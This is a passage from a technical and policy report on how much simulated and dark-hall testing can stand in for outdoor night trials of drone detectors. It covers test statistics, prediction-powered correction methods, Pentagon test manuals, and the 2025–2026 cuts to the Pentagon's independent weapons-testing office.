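Finally, the team should check that matching failures have the same cause. A detector might miss a pedestrian in simulation because the image is too noisy, and miss the same pedestrian outdoors because of glare from a headlamp. The model-car researchers found the cause of one failure by replacing the sensor's output with the true positions of the obstacles. A night-testing team could try a fix in both settings. If a longer exposure lets the detector find the pedestrian in simulation but not outdoors, the two misses probably have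 different causes, and the simulation has not yet reproduced the real one.

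## How much statistical confidence simulated nights can add

Even if a simulator reproduces real failures and their causes, a team still has to decide how many nights to simulate and how many to fly. The team can test far more combinations of conditions in simulation than outdoors, but extra simulated runs cannot show how much the simulator differs from reality.

### Counting the runs

Suppose a drone has to work in six light levels, four cloud states and three moon heights, at five ranges, against four types of target. That makes 1,440 combinations. One successful run in each would prove little, because a detector that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single run.

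Testers can work out how many runs must succeed in a row. If the detector's true success rate is R, its chance of passing n independent runs in a row is Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 95%, testers need 0.95ⁿ to be 0.05 or less, which takes 59 successful runs in a row.

| Success rate to show, with 95% confidence | Runs without a failure | Runs for all 1,440 combinations |
|---|---|---|
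| 90% | 29 | 41,760 |
| 95% | 59 | 84,960 |
| 99% | 299 | 430,560 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,312,800 |

At 20 runs a night, 84,960 real runs would take 4,248 nights, or more than eleven years, even if sky conditions were suitable every night. If each simulated run takes 30 seconds, 100 computers could complete the same number in about seven hours.

The runs have to be independent, so 59 frames from one video count as little more than one run.

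The rule is also strict. A detector that works 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 runs without a failure, so it would fail at least once in about 640 of the 1,440 combinations. Testers can allow one failure and keep the same confidence if they make 93 runs. A detector that worked exactly 95% of the time in every combination would still, by chance, succeed in all 59 runs in about 70 of them.

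A buyer who only needs the average success rate can do far fewer runs. Fifty-nine successes on nights drawn at random from the mix the drone will fly in support a 95% success rate across that mix. But if moonless overcast nights make up 4% of the mix, the detector could fail on all of them and still reach 95% overall.

### Testing fewer combinations

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs by covering every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. In this example, 30 well-chosen combinations cover all the pairs, such as each light level with each range and each cloud state with each target. Thirty is the minimum because light level and range alone form 30 pairs. At 59 runs per combination, the total falls from 84,960 to 1,770.

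The method assumes that failures depend on only one or two conditions. NIST, the American standards institute, found that one or two factors caused most of the software failures it studied, and that progressively fewer involved three or more. A detector may not follow that pattern at night. It might cope with dim light, haze or long range alone, and with any two together, but not with all three. The 30 combinations include at most 300 of the 818 possible sets of three conditions, and covering all 818 would take at least 120 combinations. For autonomous vehicles, NIST suggests testing all combinations of five to seven factors for high assurance. The drone example has only five factors, so the team would have to test all 1,440 combinations to meet that standard.

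*M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that the choice of factors also matters. If the drone team treats cloud and moon height as a single factor with 12 values, covering every pair of values takes at least 72 combinations, but it also covers every combination of cloud, moon height and any one other condition. Some combinations may be impossible or redundant, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) handles these with explicit constraints. For example, if one of the six light levels is moonless, the moon's height makes no difference at that level, so 160 of the 1,440 combinations are duplicates.

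*M³-Test* evaluates a reduced set of test conditions by comparing the failures it finds with the results from the full set, because a set can cover many conditions and still find few failures. A drone team could run all 1,440 combinations in simulation, then count how many of the failing ones are among the 30 it plans to test outdoors.

In adaptive testing, testers use the results so far to choose the next run. If recall never rises as the light dims, they can start at a middle light level, go darker after a pass and brighter after a failure, and find the detector's limit among six levels in three steps. That assumption can be wrong. In Kidd and Spivey's experiment, the Honda slowed more for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20.

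Other adaptive methods search for failures directly. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to choose the next one. According to *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), these models can become less accurate when operating conditions change. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program picks disturbances such as weather or sensor noise and earns a larger reward for causing more probable failures. The testers must supply the probability of each disturbance. If they underestimate how often cloud covers the moon, the program will treat failures under cloud as unlikely and search for them less.

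Searching for failures also exaggerates how common they are. Suppose half of 1,000 simulated runs take place on moonless overcast nights, which make up only 5% of real nights. The detector fails on 100 of those 500 runs and on 5 of the other 500, a raw failure rate of 10.5%. Weighting each group's failure rate by its real frequency gives 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2%. Testers should report the weighted figure as the failure rate and use the raw failures to decide what to fix.

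### Why a million runs can give the wrong answer

Sampling error shrinks as the number of runs grows. If a detector succeeds in 90% of simulated runs, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points after 100 runs, 0.6 after 10,000 and 0.06 after a million. But these margins apply only to the detector's success rate in the simulator. If its success rate outdoors is 78%, the simulated estimate will still be about 12 points too high after a million runs.

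The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which testers can quantify by repeating runs, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which they can reduce only with data from new conditions. The reality gap is the second kind until someone measures it outdoors.

### Correcting the simulated average

A team can measure the gap by running some tests in both settings and then use it to correct the much larger set of simulated results:

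estimate = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

variance = s²(sim)/N + s²(difference)/n

N is the number of simulated runs and n is the number of pairs. s²(sim) is the variance of the simulated results, and s²(difference) is the variance, across pairs, of the real result minus the simulated one. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the total variance. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version of this method for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. For averages, this method is the same as a correction long used in survey statistics.

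Suppose the detector finds the target in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. The team also does 100 paired runs, scoring each detection as 1 and each miss as 0.

| | Detected outdoors | Missed outdoors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected in simulation | 77 | 14 | 91 |
| Missed in simulation | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The average difference is (2 − 14)/100, or −12 points, so the corrected estimate is 90% − 12, or 78%. The variance of the differences is 0.147, which gives:

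variance = 0.09/10,000 + 0.147/100 = 0.00148

The margin of error is therefore 7.5 points. With only its 100 outdoor runs, the team would get 79%, plus or minus 8 points. The 10,000 simulated runs add about as much precision as 13 more outdoor runs would. A million simulated runs would add almost no further precision, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

The gain is small because the simulation reproduced only 7 of the 21 outdoor misses. A correction helps when the simulated result predicts the real one run by run, so that the differences between the two vary less than the real results do. For example, simulator A in the previous section reproduced 24 of the 30 field failures, while simulator B reproduced only 4. The table assumes 10,000 extra runs on each simulator.

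| | Pairs that disagree | Margin, outdoor runs only | Margin with correction | Equivalent number of outdoor runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 16 of 100 | 8.0 points | 7.5 points | 113 instead of 100 |
| Simulator A | 12 of 200 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points | 408 instead of 200 |
| Simulator B | 52 of 200 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | 97 instead of 200 |

With simulator B, the correction makes the estimate worse. The team would do better to throw the simulated results away.

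*PPI++* (2023) reduces that risk by giving the simulated results less weight when they predict the real ones poorly. In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.62, and the estimate becomes 78.4%, plus or minus 7.2 points. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee in *PPI++*, that its intervals always improve on those from real data alone, holds only for large samples. With few pairs, the team can misjudge the weight. For normally distributed results, the method helps only if the correlation between simulated and real results exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. That threshold is 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.35 for 10. Using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the margin can also make the margin too small, so a careful team uses different pairs for each step.

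Before paying for a trial, a team can use a pilot to estimate how many real measurements simulation could replace. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) found in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that a well-weighted correction reduces the number of real measurements needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real results. The correlation in the worked example is 0.44, so the reduction is about 19%. Halving the number of outdoor runs would take a correlation of about 0.7, and cutting it by 90% would take 0.95.

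### Results from robots and cars

Tests on robots and cars show that the saving can vary. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and paired the real trials with simulated copies. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a similar correction for self-driving cars and a four-legged robot.

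| Test | Correlation | Pairs | Benefit from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections | 0.995 | 138 | Same precision as 807 real runs |
| Robot arm, software trained on one task | 0.72 | 60 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, general-purpose software | 0.59 | 60 | Over 20% fewer |
| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 0.07 | 200 | Almost none |
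| Robot arm, general-purpose software, easier starting positions | −0.05 | 60 | None |

The car result came from a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, and each run produced a measured distance instead of a pass or fail. Measured quantities suit the correction well. If a simulator always overstated a drone's detection range by 40 metres, a few pairs of simulated and real runs would be enough to correct every simulated result. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that this type of correction works best when the difference between simulated and real results is constant, even if it is large. Night testers could therefore gain more from recording the range at which the detector first finds the target than from recording only whether it did.

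The correction depends on whether individual simulated and real runs succeed and fail together, which high agreement between averages does not establish. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores over 22 combinations of robot and task. That is good evidence that simulated scores separate hard tasks from easy ones, but it does not show that individual runs match. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, recommends that every report say whether paired real trials exist and how many.

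Pairs are also hard to make at night because a team would have to reproduce each real cloud in its simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for exact pairs by training a network to predict real results from simulations, older software versions and other sites. It still needs real results from the conditions of use to correct the network's errors. Chen and Weng use a collection of simulators only to set "bets" on the next real result, and count only real results as evidence. Their margins remain valid even if the simulators are bad, and the team may stop after any run, for example when cloud arrives early.

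#### The pairs must match the conditions of use

The correction of −12 points is an average over the nights on which the team made its pairs. Suppose 80 of the 100 pairs came from clear moonlit nights and had an average difference of −5 points, while the other 20 came from overcast nights and had an average difference of −40. If 60% of the nights in use are overcast, the right correction is 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × (−40) = −26 points. If the detector's simulated success rate averages 90% in both conditions, its real success rate would be about 64%, well below the interval of 78% plus or minus 7.5 points.

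The team can weight the two groups correctly if it knows how common each will be, but 20 overcast pairs give only a rough estimate of the gap on those nights. It can't correct for a kind of night that has no pairs. An average can also hide a dangerous condition, so the team should make a separate estimate for each condition that matters to the buyer, with enough pairs in each.

### From a quarter moon to overcast starlight

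The darkest conditions are the hardest to pair with outdoor tests, and testers are most tempted to extrapolate to them, but a trend measured in brighter conditions may not hold there. Suppose outdoor tests show a recall of 90% at 0.1 lux and 78% at 0.01 lux, about the light of a quarter moon, and the simulator matches both. If recall kept falling 12 points with each tenfold drop in light, it would be 54% under overcast starlight, at 0.0001 lux. The measurements stop at 0.01 lux, so they don't support that figure, which is probably far too high given the physics.

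In the earlier photon budget, a pixel collected 0.3 electrons per frame under a quarter moon and 0.003 under overcast starlight. To distinguish that example's target from the ground under a quarter moon, with a contrast five times the noise left after averaging, the software has to average about 13,000 pixels, which a target 115 pixels across would provide. Under overcast starlight, it would need about 116 million pixels, far more than the image contains, or the same 13,000 pixels over 9,000 frames, which is five minutes of video in which nothing moves.

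The requirement grows so fast because read noise, unlike shot noise, does not fall as the light dims. A hundredfold loss of light cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of ten when shot noise dominates, and by a factor of a hundred when read noise does. A curve fitted to results in brighter light contains little information about the shift from one to the other.

Small errors in the sensor model also become larger relative to the signal as the scene gets darker. If the model misstates the signal that the chip produces in complete darkness by 0.01 electrons per pixel, the error is about 3% of the target's signal under a quarter moon but more than three times the target's signal under overcast starlight. Testers who validated the model at a quarter moon could miss the error. Even the darkest computed images in the experiment by Pais and colleagues averaged 3 electrons per pixel on the person,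 about a thousand times the target's signal under overcast starlight in this example.

The team can correct the simulator's noise model by measuring the camera's noise in a dark hall at 0.0001 lux. It would still need outdoor pairs at that light level to find out how the detector behaves there, or it could set the lower limit of the operating envelope at the darkest level it has checked. If it extrapolates below that limit, it should report the prediction separately from the tested results, because the usual margin of error doesn't include the chance that the curve has the wrong shape.

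### Tuning to a known test

All these calculations assume that the detector performs the same way in the test as on any other night. Developers who know the test hall can train on images from it, and the detector may then learn the hall's quirks, as it can learn a renderer's. This can happen without cheating, because developers keep changes that improve the score.

Choosing the version of a detector that scores highest on a test is enough to inflate the reported score. Suppose developers try 20 versions that all have a true recall of 80%, on a test with 200 targets. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 85% on average. Versions of one detector share many errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

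A simulated test can also favour the wrong detector without any tuning. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on real and computer-generated drone images. They fixed every model and setting beforehand and did not adjust the generated images. In the road debris test, all four detectors scored lower on generated images than on real ones, but their ranking stayed the same. In the traffic test, scores were higher on generated images and the ranking changed.

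| Detector | Average precision on real images (0–100) | On generated images | Rank, real / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 | 1 / 4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 | 2 / 1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 | 3 / 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 | 4 / 3 |

The detectors were within about 2 points of each other on real images, and the team did not calculate margins of error for this case, so the real order is uncertain. The generated images also showed different scenes from the real ones. But a developer who used the generated images to choose a detector would have seen RF-DETR beat Faster R-CNN by 13 points, an advantage that did not exist on the real images.

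Simulators can also be tuned to the system being tested. Badithela and colleagues adjusted their simulator's lighting to maximize the robot arm's success rate. Their paired simulated and real trials could correct for any overestimate this caused. In a night test, light is the condition under study, so tuning it this way without paired outdoor trials would undermine the result.

Testers can protect a test by keeping some targets, positions, light levels and random seeds secret, giving developers only a total score, and limiting how many versions each developer may submit. The gap between a system's scores on the known and withheld parts roughly measures how much it was tuned to the known part. If a detector finds 92% of 200 known targets and 84% of 200 withheld ones of similar difficulty, the gap is 8 points, plus or minus about 6. Once developers have seen the withheld images, the testers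 need new ones.

Testing on withheld targets in the same hall won't show that a detector has adapted to the hall's lamps or walls, since those are present in both parts. To detect this, testers need a second hall, a different image generator or an outdoor night. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs the same scenarios in three simulators and treats a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all three. This filters out failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but it would also discard a real failure that only one simulator models correctly, and it can't find failures that all three miss.

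Tuning also invalidates an old correction. If developers retrain the detector on the simulator's images, its simulated success rate might rise from 90% to 96% while its real rate stays at 78%. Subtracting the old 12-point correction would then give 84%, which is 6 points too high. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a correction holds only for the software and conditions under which the team measured it. The team therefore needs new outdoor pairs after each retraining, and the number it has limits how quickly it can approve updates.

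## What official rules accept as evidence, and who checks it

A team that has to repeat its outdoor tests after each retraining will want to submit simulated results instead. For major American weapons programmes, however, Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code requires operational testing before full-rate production, and an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count. Simulation can still supply part of the evidence under two Pentagon manuals that took effect on 9 December 2024.

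### When simulated results can replace live ones

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) applies to any "physical, mathematical, or otherwise logical and digital representation" of a system or environment that testers use in place of required live data to produce official results. Its examples include digital twins and hardware-in-the-loop simulations. The manual arguably also covers dark halls, though it does not list them, because their lamps physically represent the night sky. If so, a team that uses a dark hall must validate it, just as a team that uses rendering software must validate that software.

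The manual's examples of when simulation is appropriate are when real targets or threats are unavailable, or when scale, safety or another "defensible" constraint rules out a live test. The examples do not include saving time.

Each armed service has an operational test agency, which decides whether to accredit a simulation. The agency starts by writing down how much uncertainty it will accept. The simulation's managers then plan the validation by choosing which results to compare, which conditions to vary, and which conditions to leave fixed even though these might matter. They collect live data, compare them with the simulation's results, and report the comparison. The agency must normally decide on accreditation before the simulated runs that will count as official results.

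Two of the manual's requirements matter especially for night tests. The agency cannot accredit a simulation until the managers have validated it for the intended use and the relevant part of the operating envelope. The managers also cannot validate it with the data they used to create, fit or train it. A team that has tuned its simulation to one outdoor trial therefore needs a different trial to validate it.

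#### Statistics, extrapolation and uncertainty

The manual requires data from live and simulated tests under matching conditions, spread over as much of the envelope as possible. It also requires enough data, so the team calculates in advance, for example with a power analysis, how many runs it needs for a good chance of detecting an error of a given size.

The manual sets no general limit on acceptable error, so the agency's choice of limit largely determines how long the outdoor trial takes. Suppose hall and outdoor tests disagree in 16% of paired runs, as in the earlier worked example. For an 80% chance of detecting that the hall overstates recall by 12 percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 85 pairs, or 5 nights at 20 pairs a night. To detect an overstatement of 5 points, it needs about 500 pairs, or 25 nights. An agency under pressure to approve a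 system quickly could choose a loose limit.

Planners must collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. Where they have none, they can still learn something by varying the simulation's inputs, comparing it with a more detailed model or consulting experts, but they must discuss both the results and their limitations. The manual says that a lack of live data for part of the envelope "may prevent" accreditation for that part, so the agency has some discretion. It also allows a team to validate parts of a simulation separately, and sometimes to extrapolate using physical laws, if the team understands the limitations and quantifies the uncertainty.

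Validation reports must give numerical estimates of both statistical uncertainty and non-statistical uncertainty, the constant error that more runs don't reduce. This applies even if the team has no live data for comparison and can make only a rough estimate. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on simulation makes a similar distinction, but the guidebooks are advisory, unlike the manuals, which set requirements.

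### Test data that developers have not seen

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of systems that use AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, as most detectors do. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers an ordinary detector on a drone, but it may not cover a generative model that fills in detail in the drone's dark images. This gap is significant for night vision because invented detail could cause false detections.

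The manual distinguishes four sets of data. It uses "validation" to mean checking how a model is learning, rather than checking a simulation.

| Dataset | Use | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking its learning and adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the trained model's abilities and limits | Yes, shared with testers |
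| Independent test | Measuring its operational performance | No |

The independent test data must represent the conditions of use and include some examples unlike those in the training data. They can be real, synthetic or both. They must have no "common instance" with the other three sets, but this is a weak safeguard for video, because a detector trained on one frame will do well on the next even though the two are different images. Testers would be safer withholding whole nights and locations, and using a renderer that the developers have not used.

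The manual allows the independent data to be entirely synthetic, but any simulation that a programme needs to complement live data must go through the validation and accreditation process in Manual 5000.102. This requirement greatly limits, but does not fully rule out, approval without any real night images. Testers can still learn from a system's results on a withheld set of synthetic night images, but those results cannot officially replace outdoor ones until the agency has accredited the simulation for the conditions shown. Test plans must also state which data are real and which are synthetic.

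The same paragraph requires testers to combine the live system with virtual scenes to explore safely how it fails. When they validate this set-up, they must focus on how faithfully it represents the system's performance and the environment. Elsewhere the manual covers problems that tests on stored images would not reveal. Testers must consider whether compressing a model for a smaller computer changes its behaviour, a problem that one engineer interviewed by Song and colleagues had found. They must assess whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its operating envelope. Programmes also need a plan for monitoring the system in service and criteria for retesting it.

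### A hall validated at full moon

Suppose a team tests a drone's detector in a dark hall and outdoors under a clear full moon, at 0.25 lux. The indoor and outdoor results agree closely over several hundred pairs. The team then dims the hall to 0.0001 lux and submits the new results as evidence of how the detector performs on cloudy, moonless nights.

Under Manual 5000.102, the test agency could accredit the hall for clear nights with a full moon but not for cloudy, moonless nights, because the team has not validated it for those conditions. Cloudy, moonless nights are 2,500 times darker and also differ in their shadows, their spectrum and the camera's main kind of noise. Comparisons made at full moon provide little evidence about any of these differences.

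Physics can only partly bridge the gap. The team can calculate how many photons reach each pixel, and the hall's real camera produces real read noise, but no physical law predicts what a trained detector will do with the resulting image. The non-statistical uncertainty would also be large. For example, a stray indicator light that adds only 0.04% to the light on the target at full moon would double it in much darker conditions.

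The team would also struggle to argue that live testing is impractical. Around each new moon, about ten nights have several moonless hours of darkness. If 70% of nights have some cloud, about seven of those ten would be cloudy, compared with 0.6 suitable nights a month for the clear half-moon in the earlier example. Finding a dark enough site is harder. Even under cloud, the German lake where Jechow and colleagues measured had nearly seven times as much light as the hall. If the team flew there, its outdoor results would support the hall tests only at about the lake's light level.

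Manual 5000.101 also raises the question of who has used the hall. If the developers tuned the detector there, dimmer images from the same hall would be new but hardly independent, so testers would also need some outdoor recordings withheld from the developers.

The team could still use the dim-light results to plan its outdoor flights. Cloudy, moonless nights should stay outside the approved envelope until it has made those flights.

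### The directive on autonomous weapons

Systems that select and attack targets without further human action also come under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from 25 January 2023. It requires realistic developmental and operational testing, and evidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Developers must also retest after changing the software. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, notes that people must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways.

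For a weapon meant for use at night, realistic conditions must include darkness, but the directive is too general to settle whether a dark hall is realistic enough. The two manuals are much more specific on this. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and says the directive revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it.

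In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been published, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again. Congress has also legislated on how exceptions are reported, in a section of the 2026 defence act called "Notification of waivers", which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* also lists.

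### British, European and UN rules

The UK's main rule on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, whose version 1.1 dates from 13 November 2024. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the publication's standard is "appropriate human oversight", and wider British doctrine calls for meaningful human control, with people involved in ways that suit the context. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a public report by the senior officers responsible for carrying out its AI policy.

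Human oversight and validated simulation address different risks. An operator can reject a false detection, but when the camera's picture is nearly black, the operator may be unable to notice a person the detector missed. A dark-hall test would provide better evidence about oversight if operators took part and testers recorded which of the detector's mistakes the operators caught.

European and UN rules for automated driving are more like Manual 5000.102. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, in its original 2022 text, lets a manufacturer use simulation to support the approval of a fully automated vehicle if its simulation tools are credible. Credibility depends on five properties:

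- Capability: what the tools can simulate, and the risks of relying on them.
- Accuracy: how well they reproduce real data.
- Correctness: how sound their data and algorithms are.
- Usability: what training and experience their users need.
- Fitness for purpose: how well they suit the vehicle and its intended operating conditions.

The manufacturer must document how it checked the code, compared simulated results with real ones and estimated the remaining uncertainty. UN guidelines on automated driving use the same five properties. They also combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after the vehicle goes into service. UN Regulation 171, on driver-assistance systems, includes similar principles for simulation.

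Like the American manual, the European rules set no single figure for how closely a simulation must match reality. The main difference is that European manufacturers propose their own accuracy requirements for an approval authority to assess, while in the American military system a government test agency writes the criteria. The manufacturer knows its simulator best but gains from a lenient limit, so the European procedure depends heavily on the authority's expertise. Regulators can avoid this problem by relying on physical performance tests, as the American braking standard FMVSS 127 does, but they can then check far fewer conditions.

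### The office that reviews the evidence

American test agencies are separate from the programme offices that develop weapons, but they belong to the armed services that want the weapons. Congress therefore created an independent office in 1983, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. For programmes on its oversight list, the office approves the plan for using simulation, reviews the validation plans and analyses the results itself. It can also allow official simulated runs before accreditation. Other programmes must still follow the manuals, but without this outside review.

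On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). By January 2026, the office had recovered to 45 posts. The table shows GAO's figures for five of the office's units, so the columns do not add up to the office's totals.

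| Unit | Posts, May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The air and land units, which would probably review most drones and armoured vehicles with night cameras, recovered the least. The land unit had about a quarter of its former posts.

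The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. The staff cuts do not explain all of the drop. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, there were 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post in January 2026, up from 2.1 before the cuts. The order also ended the office's contractor support, and the disruption left staff without proper access to test data for about two months.

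Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise, and that they thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Their accounts are good evidence of reduced capacity, but GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a problem the office missed. For night tests, the loss of expertise matters as much as the number of staff, because a reviewer unfamiliar with night cameras might accept a test hall's results without asking for the lamps' spectrum.

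Staff also worried that the services could avoid operational tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a streamlined route for getting new equipment into service. As of February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this route. GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

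The Pentagon justified the cuts by saying that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. In a November 2025 speech, he defended the wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit, because troops who wait years for a night camera face danger in the meantime. But a weak test can shift the risk to the troops, who may be the first to discover that the camera's detector fails under cloud.

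Critics also dispute the saving. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues in *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more money than the cuts save. That is a plausible prediction, but the Pentagon has not published an analysis to support its savings figure either. Members of the congressional armed services committees wrote to Hegseth on 12 August 2026 that, as of May, the department had provided neither a justification for the cuts nor the analysis of their effects that Congress had required (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

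### Test reports leave public view

The office's annual reports were a main source of public information on how well major weapons performed in tests. On 30 July 2026, its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified reports. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), readers now need a military identity card that requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon said it did this because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses.

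Critics replied that the law requires public reports. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, cited the 1983 law that created the office and a 2011 law on posting reports to Congress online. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that hiding weapons' faults could lead to service members' deaths. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes an older case that supports the critics' argument for independent testing. Congress gave the office responsibility for live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

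The removal was also incomplete. POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, although the links to them were gone, and it published copies.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for some night-test results. An opponent who knew the light level and distance at which a drone stops detecting people would know when to move. That could justify withholding those figures, but not whole reports. The office could still publish whether testers validated their simulation outdoors, on how many nights, and whether the drone is approved for conditions they didn't test. The public could then judge the quality of the evidence without learning the drone's limits.

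### Ten military AI projects

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how programmes apply the Pentagon's guidance on AI. Auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, whose uses of AI included automatic target recognition. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

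The first result is not necessarily bad, since a team that looks for risks should find some. The second is hard to interpret because the principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a team that does not monitor its detector may not notice when an update or a change of season makes it worse. Manual 5000.101 requires a monitoring plan for the systems it covers. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and the survey did not test any of the systems.

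The division that helps projects apply the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. A council meant to help parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during that time.

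GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both but had carried out neither by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment".
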